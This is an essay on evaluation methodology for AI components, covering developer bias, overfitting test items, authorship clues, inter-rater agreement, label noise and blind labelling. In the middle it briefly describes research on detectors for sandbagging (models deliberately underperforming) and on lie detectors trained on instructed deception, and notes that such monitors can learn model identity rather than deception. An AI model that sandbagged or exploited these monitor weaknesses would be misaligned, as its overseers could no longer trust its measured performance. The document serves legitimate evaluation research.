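People who know a system well still misjudge it, which limits the developer effect. Mullick and Tüzün recorded 106 predictions about their experiments before the runs that tested them, and 34 were wrong. If developers are wrong that often about their own components, some of the test items they expect to be easy will be hard.

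### Changing the component and scoring it again

After writing and scoring a probe set, developers usually look at the failures, change the component and run the same items again.

Suppose the first version of the summary checker gets 48 of the 60 items right, and would also get 80% right on new items that the developer wrote in the same way. Four of the 12 failures occur because the checker overlooks the word "not" in the source. The developer fixes this, which also helps on new items. For five other failures, the developer adds notes to the instructions that help only with those items, such as a remark about museums that open after building work. The last three items still fail.

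| Version of the checker | Score on the 60 items | Accuracy on new items |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 48 (80.0%) | 80.0% |
| After the fix for "not" | 52 (86.7%) | 86.7% |
| After the five notes | 57 (95.0%) | 86.7% |

The overlooked word caused a third of the errors, so the fix lowers the error rate on new items from 20% to 13.3%. In total, the score rises by 15 points and accuracy on new items by 6.7 points. The developer sees only the score, which makes the five notes look more useful than the fix. If the notes also make the checker fail on one in fifty of the new items it would otherwise get right, accuracy on new items falls from 86.7% to 84.9%, while the score stays at 95%.

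The score can rise even when no version is better than another. Suppose the developer tries ten wordings of the instructions, each with a true accuracy of 85%, and the mistakes made under one wording are unrelated to those made under another. The best of the ten will get about 55 of the 60 items right on average, or 92%. In practice, different wordings fail on many of the same items, so the gain from picking the highest-scoring one is usually smaller.

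Changing the items has a similar effect. If a developer decides that four of the 12 failures were unfair and deletes them, the score rises from 48/60 (80%) to 48/56 (85.7%) with the same checker. Some of the 48 successes may be just as unfair, but the developer has little reason to look at them.

*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) describes the same asymmetry among researchers who develop methods for analysing biological data. When their own method gives a noticeably bad result, these researchers are likely to look for a bug, but they accept a bad result from a competing method. They may also develop several variants and report only the one that did best on their example data.

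New items from the same developer would expose the five notes and the lucky wording, as they would other overfitting, but they would not expose a match between the items and the checker's rules. Real sentences that the developer had not seen while working on the checker could expose both kinds of problem.

### Clues in the way items were written

A component may also get items right by picking up on their author's habits. Mullick and Tüzün looked for such clues in 84 of their questions, 40 of which concerned an outdated record. They trained a simple classifier on only the words of the questions, with no information about the memory. Its AUROC was 0.80, compared with the 0.50 expected if the wording gave no clues.

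The words the classifier relied on suggested that the questions had different authors. Many questions about outdated records were individually worded, while many of the others reused templates. Mullick and Tüzün therefore made an authorship-matched set of 36 questions. They had every question rewritten in one voice and balanced the set so that, on each topic, a third of the questions concerned an outdated record. The classifier's AUROC on this set was 0.35 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.54), so it no longer did better than guessing.

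The 84 questions came from eight recipes, and in six of these every question had the same answer. For example, none of the 21 questions about stable facts of a person's identity concerned an outdated record, while all 13 about information the memory was supposed to forget did. Ranking the questions by recipe alone gave an AUROC of 0.97. Rewriting could not remove this deeper problem, because a question about someone's identity is still recognisable as one after rewording. Only one recipe, about events that had passed, had a useful number of both answers, with eight questions of each.

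The developer of the summary checker could make the same mistake by writing unsupported sentences mostly about dates and supported ones mostly about people. To avoid it, the developer would need both supported and unsupported sentences about each topic.

A small matched set also gives imprecise results. On the 36 questions, seeing the summary of the memory appeared to help all three language models tested, but only Opus 5's improvement was clearly more than chance. In a larger matched set of 162 questions, a classifier could still predict the answers from the wording, with an AUROC of 0.84.

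Clues raise a component's score only if it can use them. GPT-4.1 mini, which had no training on the questions, did no better than chance when given only the 84 questions. The developer could hide the source passages and ask one language model to guess the answers, but this check may therefore miss clues that a trained classifier would find.

But training is not always necessary. Opus 5 reached an AUROC of 0.70 from the questions alone, perhaps because some questions sound as if the answer might have changed. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.37, so its guesses tended to be wrong. The same wording can therefore raise one component's score and lower another's, which matters when a developer uses the set to choose between them.

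### Changing the source instead of the question

Mullick and Tüzün's main test avoids clues in the questions altogether. It pairs each of 148 questions with three versions of the same memory. One question is about what to expect on the user's next trip to Carnival in Brazil. In one version the trip is going ahead, in another the user has cancelled it, and in the third there is no record of a trip. A model given only the question must score exactly 0.50, because the question is the same each time.

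This design can create new clues in the memory itself. In the 88 questions about information the user had since replaced, the version with the relevant outdated record always had one to three more names in its summary's list of outdated names. A program could pick out that version every time by measuring only the length of the list. Mullick and Tüzün therefore added a version that listed a different outdated name, with the same number of names and the same counts. The name lookup still picked the right version 95% of the time, and the language models 88 to 97% of the time, so they must have been using the names themselves.

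For the summary checker, the developer could pair the sentence "The museum opened a year late" with one passage that reports the delay and another that does not. A checker that looked only at the sentence could not get both cases right. However, the passage that reports the delay will probably share more words with the sentence, so a checker that only counts shared words could still score well.

### Recognising the model instead of the lie

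When models write the test items, a detector may learn to recognise a model's style. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found an extreme case in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (ICLR 2026). They tested detectors for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The detectors were classifiers that used a numerical representation of a model's text.

Recall was 89% (95% interval 82% to 94%) when the evaluation mixed texts from different models, but only 2% (0% to 8%) when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model. The classifiers could also separate one model's honest texts from another's, because they had learned to tell which model wrote a text.

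The low recall does not mean there was nothing to find. Another method, which checks whether a model behaves consistently in different contexts, had a recall of 67% and wrongly flagged 5% of honest cases.

The comparison between two groups of honest texts would be easy to adapt for the summary checker. The developer could run the checker on supported sentences from real summaries and on supported sentences written by hand. If it flags one group much more often, it may be responding to who wrote the sentences, although one group could also be harder to check.

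Clues can remain even when one model writes everything. Researchers sometimes train activation classifiers to detect lies by instructing a model to be honest in half of the cases and deceptive in the other half. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) distinguishes two labels in such data, whether the instruction was deceptive and whether the model actually lied. If the model lies in a share *h* of cases under the honest instruction and a share *d* under the deceptive one, the two labels agree in this share of cases:

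½ × [(1 − *h*) + *d*]

With *h* at 4% and *d* at 96%, the labels agree 96% of the time, so a classifier that detected only the instruction would look like an excellent lie detector. As a control, the researchers inserted responses that made no true or false claim. The classifiers still distinguished the two instructions.

### Developers' results in other fields

Other fields have compared developers' tests of their own tools with tests by outsiders. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, did this for nine tools that clinicians use to estimate whether a prisoner or patient will offend again, using results from 104 samples totaling 30,165 people. When a designer of the tool was an author of the study, the diagnostic odds ratio was 6.22 (95% interval 4.68 to 8.26). In the other studies it was 3.08 (2.45 to 3.88). If sensitivity and specificity were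 equal, both would be about 71% in the first group of studies and 64% in the second.

The finding is less secure than those intervals suggest. Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers. In their main analysis, Singh and colleagues counted people at moderate risk as high-risk. When they counted them as low-risk instead, they found no clear effect. The effect was only borderline when they adjusted for offence type, ethnicity and age.

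The two groups of studies also covered different tools. A psychopathy checklist that was originally a personality measure accounts for 21 of the 92 independent samples and none of the designers'. Tools that leave the final rating to a clinician's judgment generally did better than tools that add up a fixed score, and they were used in half of the designers' samples and 28% of the independent ones. The difference in tool type can't explain most of the gap, though. The ratio was 5.38 for designers and 2.56 for others among fixed-score tools, and 8.60 and 5.07 among judgment-based tools. Neither comparison was statistically significant on its own.

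Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini (2008), in *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?*, had earlier found a smaller gap for three of the fixed-score tools. People's scores correlated with reoffending at 0.37 in studies by the tools' authors and 0.28 in independent studies. The gap remained when Blair and colleagues left out the studies that first validated each tool, so those studies can't fully explain it. Lilienfeld and Jones (2008), in *Allegiance Effects in Assessment*, note that researchers had previously suggested a similar effect in studies of psychotherapy.

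Two other reviews, which Singh and colleagues discuss, found similar AUROCs in designers' and independent studies. Designers of two of the tools wrote one, and designers of other tools supervised the thesis that contained the other. The designers' interest in the result is a reason for caution, but the reviews also had some methodological advantages. Unlike Blair and colleagues' review, the designers' review included unpublished studies and avoided counting the same people twice. The evidence from this field favours a developer effect but doesn't settle its size.

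Buchka and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by following the same pairs of methods across papers. The methods prepare data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. For 19 pairs, the paper that introduced the newer method compared it with the older one, and later papers by other researchers compared the same two. The newer method ranked higher in 18 of the 19 original comparisons (95%), but in only 64% of the 77 later ones.

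Many of the newer methods probably were real improvements, since they still won more than half of the later comparisons. Buchka and colleagues did not search the literature systematically, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers had introduced a method. Buchka and colleagues recorded only which method won, not by how much, so the percentages don't show how far each paper overstated a method's performance.

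### Innocent explanations

Designers may get better results because they use their tools correctly. Singh and colleagues suggest that designers may train the people who administer a tool more carefully and follow the manual more closely. Designers may also test the tool on the kind of people and offences it was made for. Nine of their 12 samples concerned only violent offending, compared with 39 of the 92 independent ones. Singh and colleagues found no evidence that training or agreement between raters explained the better results, but rater training was reported for only about a third of the samples.

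Selective publication could also produce a gap, even if the tests are unbiased. If researchers submit a paper only when their new method wins, nearly every introductory paper will report a win, and some of those wins will be due to luck and won't recur in later comparisons. A developer who shows colleagues the probe set only after the checker has reached 95% is selecting results in the same way.

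Correct use matters for AI components too. A colleague who tests the summary checker might give it whole paragraphs instead of sentences, or use the wrong threshold, and get a score that is too low. The developer's score would then be the better guide to performance in the product, as long as the product gives the checker the kind of input it was designed for. FR-Bank's poor records show that a developer can't assume it will.

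Having one person build a tool and another supply the test cases would help separate these explanations, but this seems to be rare. *Popularity and performance of bioinformatics software* reviewed 153 papers on tools that analyse groups of genes. Only 61 contained any validation, and one of the least common methods was to have one person collect samples and another use the tool to guess where they came from.

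*Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) takes two methods from different papers, repeats each paper's evaluation of its own method, and then evaluates each method on the other paper's data and criteria. Because the same team runs every evaluation, differences in skill between the original developers and later users affect the results less.

Two developers who had each built a summary checker could do the same with their probe sets. In this invented example, each checker does better on its own developer's items:

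| | Developer A's items | Developer B's items |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A's checker | 95% | 86% |
| Developer B's checker | 84% | 92% |

The checkers average 93.5% on their own developer's items and 85% on the other developer's, a difference of 8.5 points. An easier set or a better checker would raise both averages equally, so neither can explain the difference. Each developer can run their own checker on both sets, so misuse can't explain it either. But with 60 items in each set, sampling error could be as large as about eight points in either direction, so the developers would need more items to measure the effect with any precision.

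## What labels from one rater can and cannot show

When two developers exchange probe sets, the labels come with them, so developer A's checker may do worse on B's items partly because A and B disagree about which sentences are unsupported. Someone has to examine the labels to find out whether this is happening.

A rater may label the same item differently later, other raters may disagree with the label, or the label may be wrong. In the invented example, the developer might mark "The museum took two years to build" as supported today and again next month, and a colleague might mark it as supported too. Both could still be wrong, since the builders might have been converting an old warehouse. A developer who works alone can check only whether their own labels stay the same over time.

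### Labelling the same items twice

A rater can check their own consistency by labeling some items again without looking at the earlier labels. Few researchers do this. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a count by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported such a check. One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues seemed never to have heard of it: "check over your own work? I don't know that that's ever been done."

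Asking a rater to judge the same items more than once can reveal that the rater is barely reading. In *PriorProof* (2026), a study of how novel the techniques in formal proofs are, raters chose between two proofs at a time. Each rater saw twelve pairs three times and scored a point for each of the 36 choices that matched their own majority choice for that pair. The lowest possible score is 24, and random choices would average 27. Three raters scored between 33 and 35. A fourth scored 28, after spending about seven seconds on comparisons designed to take at least 90. The researchers designed the check after becoming suspicious of this rater, so it was not an independent test, but 28 is clearly below the other scores.

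A good result on repeated items is harder to interpret. For *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (Lin, Nelson and colleagues, 2026), one author read 250 notes by social-service caseworkers and labelled each with the client's most urgent need, choosing from 18 options. Twenty-five of the notes appeared twice on the same sheet, and the author gave each the same label both times. A rater who gave a different label on 11% of repeats in the long run would still match all 25 about one time in twenty. The author may also have remembered some of the notes from earlier in the sheet. No second person labelled the notes, so the result is evidence only of the author's consistency.

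*Correction as Annotation* (2026) used a longer gap. Working alone, its author analysed the grammar of medieval Latin documents, in which stock phrases recur. When a phrase came up again weeks or months later, the author gave it the same analysis in 99.3% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of label. The paper points out that a second annotator might still have analysed the phrases differently, and that stock phrases are the easiest material to label consistently.

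A rater can be consistent on one kind of question and inconsistent on another in the same set. For *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), annotators marked faults in AI-written descriptions of video clips, then went through 90 of them a second time. In the Italian descriptions, they marked English-sounding wording again in 80% of the cases where they had marked it the first time, but a missing name in only 33%.

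If each question has one right answer, a rater who labels the same items twice and gives different answers has made mistakes. For example, if the rater changes 10% of yes-or-no labels on the second pass, one label in each changed pair must be wrong, so at least 5% of all the labels from the two passes are wrong. But a rater who changes no labels may have made the same mistakes both times. A repeat check can therefore put an upper limit on a rater's accuracy, but not a lower one.

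Consistency may still be a clue to accuracy. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) compared language models' ratings of conversations with the participants' own answers to a depression questionnaire. Models whose ratings changed little from run to run tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.76). Agreement among a model's ratings of different symptoms, another kind of consistency, had almost no relation to accuracy (0.02). A model's ratings of a person can agree across symptoms and all be wrong in the same way.

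### Measuring agreement with kappa

Suppose a colleague now labels the developer's 60 items independently. These results are invented:

| | Colleague: unsupported | Colleague: supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: unsupported | 29 | 1 | 30 |
| Developer: supported | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 33 | 27 | 60 |

They agree on 55 of 60 items, or 91.7%. But two people who assigned labels at random would also agree on some items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains. The developer called 50% of the items unsupported and the colleague 55%, so chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.50. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

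kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.917 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.83.

Next, they label 60 sentences from customers' summaries. Again the developer alone calls one sentence unsupported and the colleague alone calls four. This time they agree that one sentence is unsupported and 54 are supported. Raw agreement is still 91.7%, but the developer used "unsupported" for only 2 sentences and the colleague for 5. At those rates, they would agree on 88.9% of sentences by chance, so kappa is only 0.25.

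The low kappa reflects a real problem that the raw agreement does not show. The raters agreed on only one of the six sentences that at least one of them called unsupported. The labels are therefore least dependable on the sentences the checker is meant to find.

Real data show the same effect. In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), three raters judged how relevant engineering documents were to a search. One pair of raters agreed on 76.7% of items, with a kappa of 0.51. Another pair agreed on 77.2%, but their kappa was 0.36. These figures imply chance agreement of about 52% for the first pair and 64% for the second.

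If both raters assign one and the same label to every item, chance agreement is 100% and the formula for kappa becomes zero divided by zero. Kappa is then "undefined, not 1.0", as *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) notes about one of its own batches. Harvey and colleagues also say there is no accepted threshold for a good kappa. Publishing the full two-by-two table is more informative than publishing the agreement rate or kappa alone.

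### What a second rater can reveal

A lone rater may be much stricter or more lenient than other people and have no way of noticing. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), two experienced annotators found stigma in 30.0% and 24.7% of the items in one round, while an annotator who was new to the project found it in 66.7%. The newcomer therefore could not have agreed with either colleague on more than about 63% of the items. If the newcomer had labelled the items alone, stigma would have seemed more than twice as common as either colleague found it, even though the labels could have been perfectly consistent with each other.

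Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, found even weaker agreement in an astronomy pilot. The study tests computer-generated research questions against what astronomers published later. For each of 90 questions, raters decided whether later papers had answered it, partly addressed it, raised it without resolving it, or ignored it. The first rater was an author without expertise in the field, and the second was a professional annotation team. Five language models also labelled the questions.

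The first annotator's kappa was 0.17 with the professional team and between −0.03 and 0.10 with the models. If that annotator had worked alone, the study could have reported what share of the questions later papers had answered, but it could not have shown that other raters would give a very different figure. The professional team agreed with the models only slightly more, with a kappa of 0.17 to 0.26. The team's confidence didn't predict closer agreement either, since its kappa with the study's main model was 0.11 on the 31 questions where it was most sure.

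Mao blames the categories more than the raters. The instructions included worked examples, but each reader still had to decide how much evidence "substantially" answers a question. A developer who writes both the instructions and the labels may never notice this kind of ambiguity, because they resolve it the same way every time.

Having other raters relabel some of the items helps to a limited extent. For *Beyond the Flag* (2026), one rater sorted 516 online posts into four levels of suicide risk. Three psychiatrists then independently relabelled 20 of the posts. Each pair disagreed on two or three posts, never by more than one level. The paper concludes that other clinicians can follow the written instructions, but doesn't treat the 20 posts as proof that the other 496 labels are reliable.

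### Raters can agree and be wrong

Agreement between raters doesn't make their labels correct. Raters may misunderstand a concept in the same way, or follow the same bad instructions, as Harvey and colleagues warn. If the instructions for the summary checker told raters to ignore changes of emphasis, the developer and the colleague could agree perfectly while both missed every sentence that turns "may close" into "will close".

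Labels from language models can be consistent and still differ from those of human raters, as Mao's study shows. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had a kappa of 0.60 with each other but only 0.21 with the professional team. When GPT-4.1, the study's main model, labelled the questions again under identical settings, its kappa with its own earlier labels was above 0.9, but its kappa with the team was only 0.26. Since the human raters also disagreed with each other, we can't tell which labels were correct. But a researcher who had checked the labels only by comparing the two models would have thought them far more reliable than the comparison with the team suggests.

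The same caution applies when people agree with labels that a program created. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) had two annotators with doctoral-level training label 207 pairs of a question and a stored record, then compared their labels with ones a program had derived from the source data. The paper describes a match as a consistency check, because nobody had independently verified the program's labels.

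In a medical AI study, Krause and colleagues (2018) compared two ways of grading photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. One was a majority vote of doctors who graded the photographs separately, and the other was a consensus that retinal specialists reached through discussion. The discussions turned up small signs of disease that the majority vote had missed. Several raters can therefore overlook the same thing, and adding more separate votes may not correct it.

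### How wrong labels change the score

To see what mistaken labels do to a component's score, consider a yes-or-no question with one right answer. Let a be the component's accuracy and r the rater's. They agree when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right on a share ar of the items and both wrong on a share (1 − a)(1 − r), so:

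measured accuracy = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

If the component is right 80% of the time and the rater 90%, the component's measured accuracy is 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%, which is six points below its true accuracy.

Independence means that the component is no more likely to fail on items the rater gets wrong than on other items. In practice, a confusing sentence may mislead both. Let x be the share of items with a shared error, meaning that the component and the rater make the same mistake and it counts as a correct answer. The component is then wrong alone on a share 1 − a − x of the items, and the rater on 1 − r − x. They agree on everything else:

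measured accuracy = a + r − 1 + 2x

The share of shared errors can't exceed the component's error rate or the rater's, whichever is smaller. In this example it lies between 0% and 10%. For 100 items, the possibilities include:

| Both wrong | Only the rater wrong | Only the component wrong | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 70% |
| 2 (independent errors) | 8 | 18 | 74% |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 80% |
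| 10 | 0 | 10 | 90% |

A component with a true accuracy of 80% can score anywhere from 70% to 90% against labels from a rater who is right 90% of the time. If a is the component's true accuracy, r is the rater's accuracy, and the two add up to at least 1, measured accuracy lies between a + r − 1 and 1 − |a − r|.

The component wrongly loses a point when it is right and the rater is wrong, and wrongly gains one when both are wrong. Its score is too high if it shares more than half of the rater's mistakes and too low if it shares fewer. Nobody can tell which from the labels and the component's answers alone, because a shared mistake looks the same as a correct answer.

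The summary checker matched 57 of the developer's 60 labels, a score of 95%. If six of those labels are wrong, the checker's true accuracy on these items is between 85% and 95%. It disagreed with only three labels, so it must have shared at least three of the six mistakes. A perfect checker would score only 90% against the same labels. A component that matches a fallible rater almost perfectly has probably learned, or happens to share, some of the rater's mistakes.

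### Small label errors when failures are rare

A rater who is right 99% of the time can still distort the results badly when few sentences are unsupported. In the earlier example, 60 of the 3,000 sentences are unsupported. The checker flags 56 of these and wrongly flags 98 supported sentences. If the rater recognises all 60 unsupported sentences but also wrongly labels 1% of the supported ones, about 29, as unsupported, then 89 sentences have that label and about a third of those labels are wrong.

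If the checker's mistakes are independent of the rater's, it will flag about one of the 29. Its measured sensitivity is then 57/89, or 64%, although its true sensitivity is 93%. If it instead flags all 29, its measured sensitivity is 96%, and its measured precision is 55% instead of the true 36%. The measurements are this far off even though almost all the labels are correct.

### Labels that understate accuracy

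Beňová, Gregor and Šimko (2026), in *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, found that incomplete labels made models look far worse than they were. They tested six models that search for an image matching a caption, or a caption matching an image. One benchmark listed only some of the correct matches, so the others counted as mistakes. By the benchmark's labels, a model's top result was correct for 6% to 21% of 100 queries, depending on the model and the direction of the search. When people judged the same results, 54% to 90% were correct.

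In part of the study, three people labelled each result, with kappas of 0.64 to 0.68 between them. A single expert labelled much of the remaining material. The researchers also tested OpenAI's o3 as a judge. Its kappa was 0.65 with the majority vote but only 0.57 to 0.61 with each person, as we would expect if a majority vote removes some of each person's mistakes. One model can therefore look worse than another just because its evaluators used one rater instead of a majority of three.

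### Fourteen arguable ratings

*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) tests methods that convert a written survey answer into a rating from 1 to 5. One researcher set the correct rating for all 69 answers and, before running any model, judged that about 14 of those ratings were arguable. A reasonable second rater might have moved most of these up or down by one point.

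Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 matched 60 of the researcher's 69 ratings (87%) and was off by one point on the other nine. Its score would rise to 100% if all nine were among the 14 arguable answers and a second rater agreed with the model on each. It would fall to 67% (46 of 69) if the model had matched the researcher on all 14 arguable answers and the second rater changed every one of those ratings. Both extremes are unlikely, but the study had no second rater to narrow the range.

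Vera Pichardo estimates that the arguable ratings limit any method to a score of about 87% to 90%. That limit would roughly hold for a method whose choices on the arguable answers were unrelated to the researcher's. But a method that shared the researcher's habits could score higher without being any better. Pichardo also argues that the ratings can't be idiosyncratic if a general-purpose model agrees with so many of them. This argument is reasonable for the 40 answers the study classed as clear, but it provides little evidence about the arguable ones.

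Marking doubtful items in advance is still useful. The developer of the summary checker could mark them in a few minutes, then report the score with and without them. But this reveals only the doubts the developer already has, and a rater who has misunderstood the task will feel sure of many wrong labels.

### Comparing two components with one rater's labels

Labels that are too unreliable for measuring accuracy may be good enough for comparing two components. If each component's mistakes are independent of the rater's, the formula can be rewritten as:

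measured accuracy = (1 − r) + (2r − 1)a

A rater who is right 90% of the time then shrinks every difference in accuracy to 80% of its true size. A component that is 10 points more accurate than another will score 8 points higher on average, and the order stays the same.

Mao found something similar using three language models in turn as judges. None reversed any of the study's four conclusions about different ways of generating research questions, although some judges' ratings showed no difference between two methods. Mao therefore advises against quoting absolute figures without naming the rater, but defends comparisons that use the same rater throughout. But all three judges were OpenAI models, so they may have shared preferences.

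Labels from one rater can rank two components in the wrong order if one component shares more of the rater's mistakes. Against a rater who is right 90% of the time, a component with 85% accuracy and independent errors will score 78%, while a component with 80% accuracy that shares all of the rater's mistakes will score 90%. A developer using these scores would choose the less accurate component, and would not discover the mistake by relabelling the items if they gave the same labels again.

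### When there is no single right answer

So far, every item has had a correct label that a rater could miss, but some items don't have one. When a document reports "about 200 people", a newspaper editor might accept "200 people came" in the summary, while a lawyer might not. If the developer marks that claim as supported and a colleague marks it as unsupported, neither has necessarily made a mistake.

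Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of problems with labels. The examples for the summary checker are invented:

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Error: the rater doesn't follow the instructions | The developer misreads 1974 as 1947 |
| Ambiguity: the instructions are incomplete | They don't cover dropping the word "about" |
| Impossibility: the item contains too little information | The passage leaves open whether the museum was a new building |
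| Subjectivity: the answer depends on values or opinions | The summary calls the turnout "disappointing" |
| Identity: the wrong kind of person is labelling | A programmer judges contract summaries meant for lawyers |

These problems can all appear in the data as two different labels for one sentence, but they need different remedies. Retraining the rater won't help if the passage contains too little information. Harvey and colleagues describe earlier research in which managers treated widespread disagreement as carelessness and refused to pay the annotators, although the task was probably unclear.

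Lin, Nelson and colleagues had this problem with their case notes. A language model had labelled each client's most urgent need, and its labels matched one author's on 68.8% of the 250 notes. Chance agreement among the 18 options was 11.9%, so kappa was 0.65. The labels matched on 85% of the notes the model had labelled as housing, but on only 2 of the 10 it had labelled as "other", the catch-all category. Where a note described several needs, the model and the author sometimes chose different ones. A client who is about to lose both a home and a job may not have a single most urgent need. With only one person's labels, we can't tell how many of the mismatches were the model's mistakes and how many were reasonable alternatives.

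Repeated labels from several people can help separate noise from real differences of opinion. If the developer keeps accepting "200 people came" and the lawyer keeps rejecting it, they are probably applying different standards. If each changes their mind from week to week, the disagreement is more likely to be noise. Harvey and colleagues credit this idea to several researchers, including Gordon and colleagues (2021), who estimated the answer each annotator would give consistently, then compared published classifiers with those individual answers instead of a majority vote. On disputed questions, such as whether a comment is toxic, the classifiers did much worse than under the usual scoring.

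Opinions can also shift as people gain experience with a task. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and their first scores correlated only weakly with each other. When two of them scored a set of texts again, their new scores correlated more closely with each other (0.68) than with their own first scores (0.58 and 0.42). Some of these texts had produced large disagreements the first time, so some convergence was likely anyway. Still, the result shows that a first-round disagreement isn't always a lasting difference of opinion.

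Permanent differences of opinion limit how well any component can do. Suppose all customers would agree about 50 of the 60 sentences but split 60 to 40 on each of the other ten. A checker that always sided with the majority would agree with a randomly chosen customer on an average of (50 + 10 × 0.6) / 60 = 93.3% of the sentences. No checker that gives everyone the same answer can do better. Yet a checker could score 100% against the developer's labels by matching the developer's opinion on all ten disputed sentences.

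The company can remove some of this disagreement by choosing a rule, such as requiring summaries to keep words like "about". The ten sentences would then have right answers, which raters could get wrong. If newspapers and law firms want different rules, the company would need two sets of labels for those sentences, and the checker's accuracy would differ between the two groups of customers.

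## When the developer is the rater

Any rater can make some of the same mistakes as the component, but a developer who labels the test cases has more ways to do so. The developer of the summary checker may see its verdict before choosing a label, or may judge sentences by the same rule used in the checker's instructions. When comparing two versions, the developer may also know which one is supposed to be better.

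In the earlier example, a component that is right 80% of the time and a rater who is right 90% of the time made independent mistakes, which gave a score of 74%. Only the component was wrong on 18% of the items, and only the rater on 8%. Suppose the component is the checker, the rater is its developer, and the developer now sees the checker's verdicts and adopts them in half of the disagreements. The score rises to 87%, but the share of correct labels falls from 90% to 85%, because the developer corrects their own mistakes on 4% of the items and adopts the checker's mistakes on 9%. The checker is still right 80% of the time, so the score has gone from six points too low to seven points too high.

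A developer who knows which version gave each verdict can distort a comparison just as easily. Suppose an old and a new checker give different verdicts on 10 of 60 sentences, and each is right on five of those 10. If the developer wrongly settles two doubtful cases in favour of the new checker, it is marked right on seven and the old one on three. The new checker then leads by 6.7 percentage points across the 60 sentences, although the two are equally accurate.

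Blind labelling means labelling without seeing the component's output or knowing which system produced the case. It prevents both of these distortions, but a blind developer can still label cases by the same rule the checker uses.

### Labelling with the answer on screen

Many programs ask a language model for data in a fixed format and reject replies that break the format's rules. For *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) wrote a classifier that sorts rejected replies by cause, such as unwanted formatting marks around the reply, a length over the limit, or an identifier that doesn't fit the required pattern. Verma checked the classifier first without blinding and then with it.

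In the first round, Verma labelled 144 rejected replies with the classifier's category on the screen, and consulted an AI assistant when interpreting them. Verma's labels matched the classifier's on 140 (97%). Verma then froze the classifier, registered a protocol, and labelled 100 new replies with the category hidden and no AI help. Verma's labels matched the classifier's on 69 of these.

The first round had used up all the examples of the rarer categories, so the second covered only three. The drop is still there when we compare those three alone:

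| Classifier's category | Agreement, category shown | Agreement, category hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting marks around the reply | 25 of 25 | 34 of 40 |
| Text too long | 30 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Identifier doesn't fit the pattern | 27 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

Applying the first round's rates for each category to the second round's mix gives 97% agreement, so the change in mix doesn't explain the fall.

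The middle row is the most revealing. In both rounds the screen left out the middle of long replies, and hardly anyone can tell by eye whether a text has 390 characters or 410, so Verma could not have confirmed all 30 length violations by reading alone. Verma probably took the answer from the displayed category, although the AI assistant may have contributed.

Verma checked all 31 disagreements behind the lower figure against the raw replies and the error records of the program that had rejected them, and found none in which the classifier had misapplied its definitions. In 18 of them, the program had recorded a length violation that Verma couldn't confirm from the screen. The first round's unblinded 97% was poor evidence of accuracy, although the classifier may well have been that accurate. The second round's 69% was too low because the blind labels contained many mistakes that the classifier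 did not share, so a blind score can be less accurate than an unblinded one.

A rater who starts out blind to a component's output can lose the benefit by seeing it later. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models predict research ideas from papers published up to a certain date. Another model, the judge, decided whether a later paper matched a prediction. To check an earlier version of the judge, an expert labelled 80 prediction-paper pairs without seeing its verdicts. Where the expert and the judge disagreed, the expert then read the judge's verdict and reasons and reconsidered. After this review, the expert confirmed 36 of the judge's 40 matches (90%).

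This procedure can only raise agreement. If the expert and the judge made the same mistake about a pair, nobody looked at it again, but the expert could switch to the judge's view whenever they disagreed. Li and colleagues call the 90% optimistic and do not use it as the judge's precision. In a follow-up, eight annotators labelled 340 pairs without seeing the judge's output. On the pairs used to measure agreement, their kappa was only 0.135, so they hardly agreed on what counts as a match, which the single expert's 36 out of 40 had not revealed.

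If the developer of the summary checker reconsidered only the labels that the checker failed to match, they would have the same problem as if they deleted only the failed items that seemed unfair.

### Knowing which answer should win

Medical researchers have measured what happens when assessors know which patients received the new treatment. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) covers 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome. Most of the outcomes required judgment, such as how well a patient could function.

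An odds ratio here is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a lower value means a more effective treatment. On average, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the one from blinded assessors (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96). Suppose half of the untreated patients do badly, and blinded assessors find that 44% of the treated patients do. With a bias of that size, unblinded assessors would report about 34% instead of 44%, and the treatment would appear to prevent almost three times as many bad outcomes.

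The two kinds of assessor nevertheless agreed about most patients. Misjudging a few was enough to change the result, so high agreement between a developer and a blind colleague doesn't rule out a biased comparison. The effect varied greatly between trials, and the review found no clear link between its size and how involved the assessor was, though twenty-one trials may be too few to detect one. A colleague who had no part in building the new checker may still be biased by knowing which verdicts came from it.

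### One physician in several roles

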